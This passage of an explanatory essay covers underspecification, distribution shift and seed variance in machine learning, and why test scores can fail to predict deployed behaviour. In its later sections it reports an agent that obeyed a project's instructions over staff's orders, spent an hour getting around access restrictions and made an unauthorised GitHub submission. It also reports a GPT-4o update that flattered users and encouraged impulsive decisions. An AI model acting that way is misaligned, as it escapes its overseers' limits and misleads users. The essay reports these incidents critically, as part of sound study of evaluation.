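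Then the firm starts to assign vans by coin toss. Colour now matches lateness half the time, so the second network's score falls to 50% while the first still scores 95%, though neither network has changed. If the firm gave the blue vans to the quick trips instead, the second network could do much worse than guessing. Testing on more old trips would not have revealed this difference, because both networks would score the same 95% on three million of them, only with less uncertainty.

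Comparing the two networks' answers would have given the firm some warning. If the networks make mistakes independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the old trips. After the change, they disagree on 50%. The firm could notice this increase before it knew any arrival times, although it wouldn't learn which network was wrong.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on familiar data. When these networks rely on different cues, chance may determine which one the engineers get.

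A misleading cue can also predict the answers in the training data better than the real one does, so that the best-scoring network has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't in the photograph, but they would be missing if the network were used for the first diagnosis. Removing a network's reliance on such a cue can lower its score on familiar data. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a system that predicts which of two options people prefer was right 86.0% of the time in its training environment and 71.0% of the time when the misleading features carried no information. Adding training examples labelled as ties lowered the first figure to 84.2% but raised the second to 81.1%, so a developer who looked only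 at the first would have rejected the system trained with ties.

### Identical training, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, was more accurate on both kinds of picture, but its copies' accuracy also varied far more on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

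The medical example used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random starting weights for their last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave probabilities that matched the real frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but on the new type the two clearly differed in how well they matched it. A clinic that referred patients above some probability could therefore refer different people depending on which network it used. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation.

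A similar pattern appears in a newer system built on a language model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times from the same weights on 460 hours of audiobooks. On audiobooks held out of training, the share of words the runs got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 percentage points. A developer who chose the run with the fewest errors on the held-out audiobooks, the usual test, would have chosen the one with the most errors on Common Voice.

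The runs started from identical weights, so the differences between them most likely came from the order of the training examples. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on how unequally the system served different groups of speakers, but didn't remove it. Three runs of a version built on a language model about four times as large differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. These results all come from one family of systems, in English.

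Larger language models trained from scratch seem to agree more across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent words than on common ones. However, networks that make similar predictions can still rely on the same misleading cue. Even scores on standard tests can depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five fine-tuning runs on COPA, a standard reasoning task, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

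Freezing does help with underspecification in one respect. If engineers test a network on the new camera and then freeze it, the result still holds for that network next year. It may not hold for a network retrained with the same recipe and data, because the new network may have settled on another cue.

### When familiar accuracy is a good guide

Pixelated pictures are artificial. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Five of them show the range:

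| Task | Unfamiliar condition | Familiar accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Spotting toxic comments | The worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Rating product reviews | A badly served user (10th percentile) | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

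The table doesn't show how often shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a real shift had made little difference. A wheat detector trained on European fields might do badly in North America simply because wheat grows more densely there and is harder to count, so they also trained a detector on a mixture that included North American fields. It scored 63.3% on the North American pictures, against 49.6% for the detector trained without them, which means that most of the loss came from the shift and not from harder pictures. Three training methods meant to make networks more robust generally brought no improvement, except on toxic comments, where giving more weight to the group the network did worst on raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

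A large drop can still be predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, the results followed a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is a function from statistics that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A network with 90% accuracy on familiar data then gets about 78% after the shift, and one with 95% gets about 87%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

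The fit was very close for a newly collected set of ordinary photographs (R² of 0.996) and for the satellite images (0.984), and it held across different network designs, amounts of data and lengths of training. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.88 for networks already trained on other pictures and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch. A developer still needs labelled data from the new setting to find a and b, so the line is more useful for choosing between networks than for guaranteeing a particular accuracy.

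The pattern did not hold for tissue slides, where networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. This is the delivery firm's problem in real data. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some networks apparently depended on features that were no longer reliable at the new hospital. Strongly varying the training pictures, a method called data augmentation, narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

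A close linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy in use can also hide failures, because both accuracies are averages over all cases. Suppose 70% of patients at a new hospital have common conditions and 30% have a rarer one. Network A is right for 96% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 88.2% overall. Network B is right for 92% and 76%, or 87.2% overall. Based on overall accuracy, the hospital would choose A, which is worse for the 30% of patients with the rarer condition.

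Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of the groups they found covered more than half of the shifted data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray networks at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Networks that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the lining around the lungs. The method deliberately looks for examples where otherwise better networks do worse, so these shares show how much an average can hide, not how badly networks do on a typical group of patients.

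When networks' accuracy on new data follows a line against their accuracy on the original test data, the rate at which pairs of networks agree can follow a similar line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this to estimate accuracy on unlabelled new data. The delivery firm could try this with its two networks, but it would learn nothing if both relied on van colour.

Testing for a known shortcut is hard because the informative cases are rare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks corrected for shortcuts did significantly worse on the final test than on the validation data used to choose between corrections. In most of the datasets, the validation data had only two examples from each minority group. If a useless correction has a 50% chance of getting each example right, it has a 25% chance of getting both right. A developer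 who tries twenty independent corrections of this kind has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that gets both right.

### When the weights stay fixed but the system changes

An image classifier receives one picture and gives one answer, so its weights largely determine its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, notes and tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently in two harnesses.

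Memory can also make a test result out of date, as it did for the agents that carried old notes into newer versions of GitLab. In a 2025 account of a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI reported that stored information about a user sometimes made flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general. There is much less evidence about memory that builds up over months of ordinary use than about distribution shift. Evaluators usually test a system with an empty memory or one they have written themselves, but after a few months of use the memory is different for every user.

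A system can also meet conditions its tests didn't cover just by running for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a system built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the tests before release had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, staff had told the system to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access that had led earlier systems to give up.

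Suppose a system takes a forbidden step once in 10,000 actions. If that rate stays constant, a test run of 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of including such a step, and a run of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. OpenAI found that its systems became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so the rate may rise as a run continues, which would make short tests even less informative. Some failures also consisted of steps that each looked acceptable alone, and a test that judges single actions would miss these however many actions it covered.

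OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the system to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new tests accompanied safer behaviour in use, which suggests that tests can predict behaviour when they resemble the work people give the system. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own system and gives no figures for this result, and its staff could write the tests only after seeing the failures.

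### The GPT-4o update

Developers also replace frozen systems with new versions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that users get little information about how often this happens. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update within days of its release, even though it had passed its tests.

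OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

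A modest increase in the weight given to user approval can make training favour flattery, even if what each reward measures stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval counts for more than a third.

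Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. More trials with the same measures would probably not have helped, because user approval was one of those measures and had also contributed to the problem. Something similar happened to the imaginary CodeBot, but here engineers trained, froze and tested the new weights before most users received them. A release schedule gives developers a chance to catch such a change if they are looking for it.

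OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the network receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm while the faulty weights were still in use. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was possible because the previous version still existed as a fixed set of weights whose behaviour OpenAI knew. If CodeBot had learned from every conversation, engineers would have had to save copies along the way and work out which was the last good one. Testers can also give the old and new fixed versions the same inputs and attribute any consistent difference to the weights, provided the instructions, memory and tools are the same.

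Tests of an agent are harder to repeat exactly. When OpenAI replayed the situations in which its long-running system had misbehaved, the same action didn't always recur, because the system's choices are partly random and its surroundings can't be rebuilt perfectly. If a forbidden action occurs in 20% of runs, five replays will all avoid it about a third of the time, even if a fix has done nothing. Testers therefore need many replays to show that a fix works, whether or not the weights are frozen.

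A rollback also can't reverse what a system has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission, but other people working on the project had already seen the method, and a series of later record-setting entries used it.
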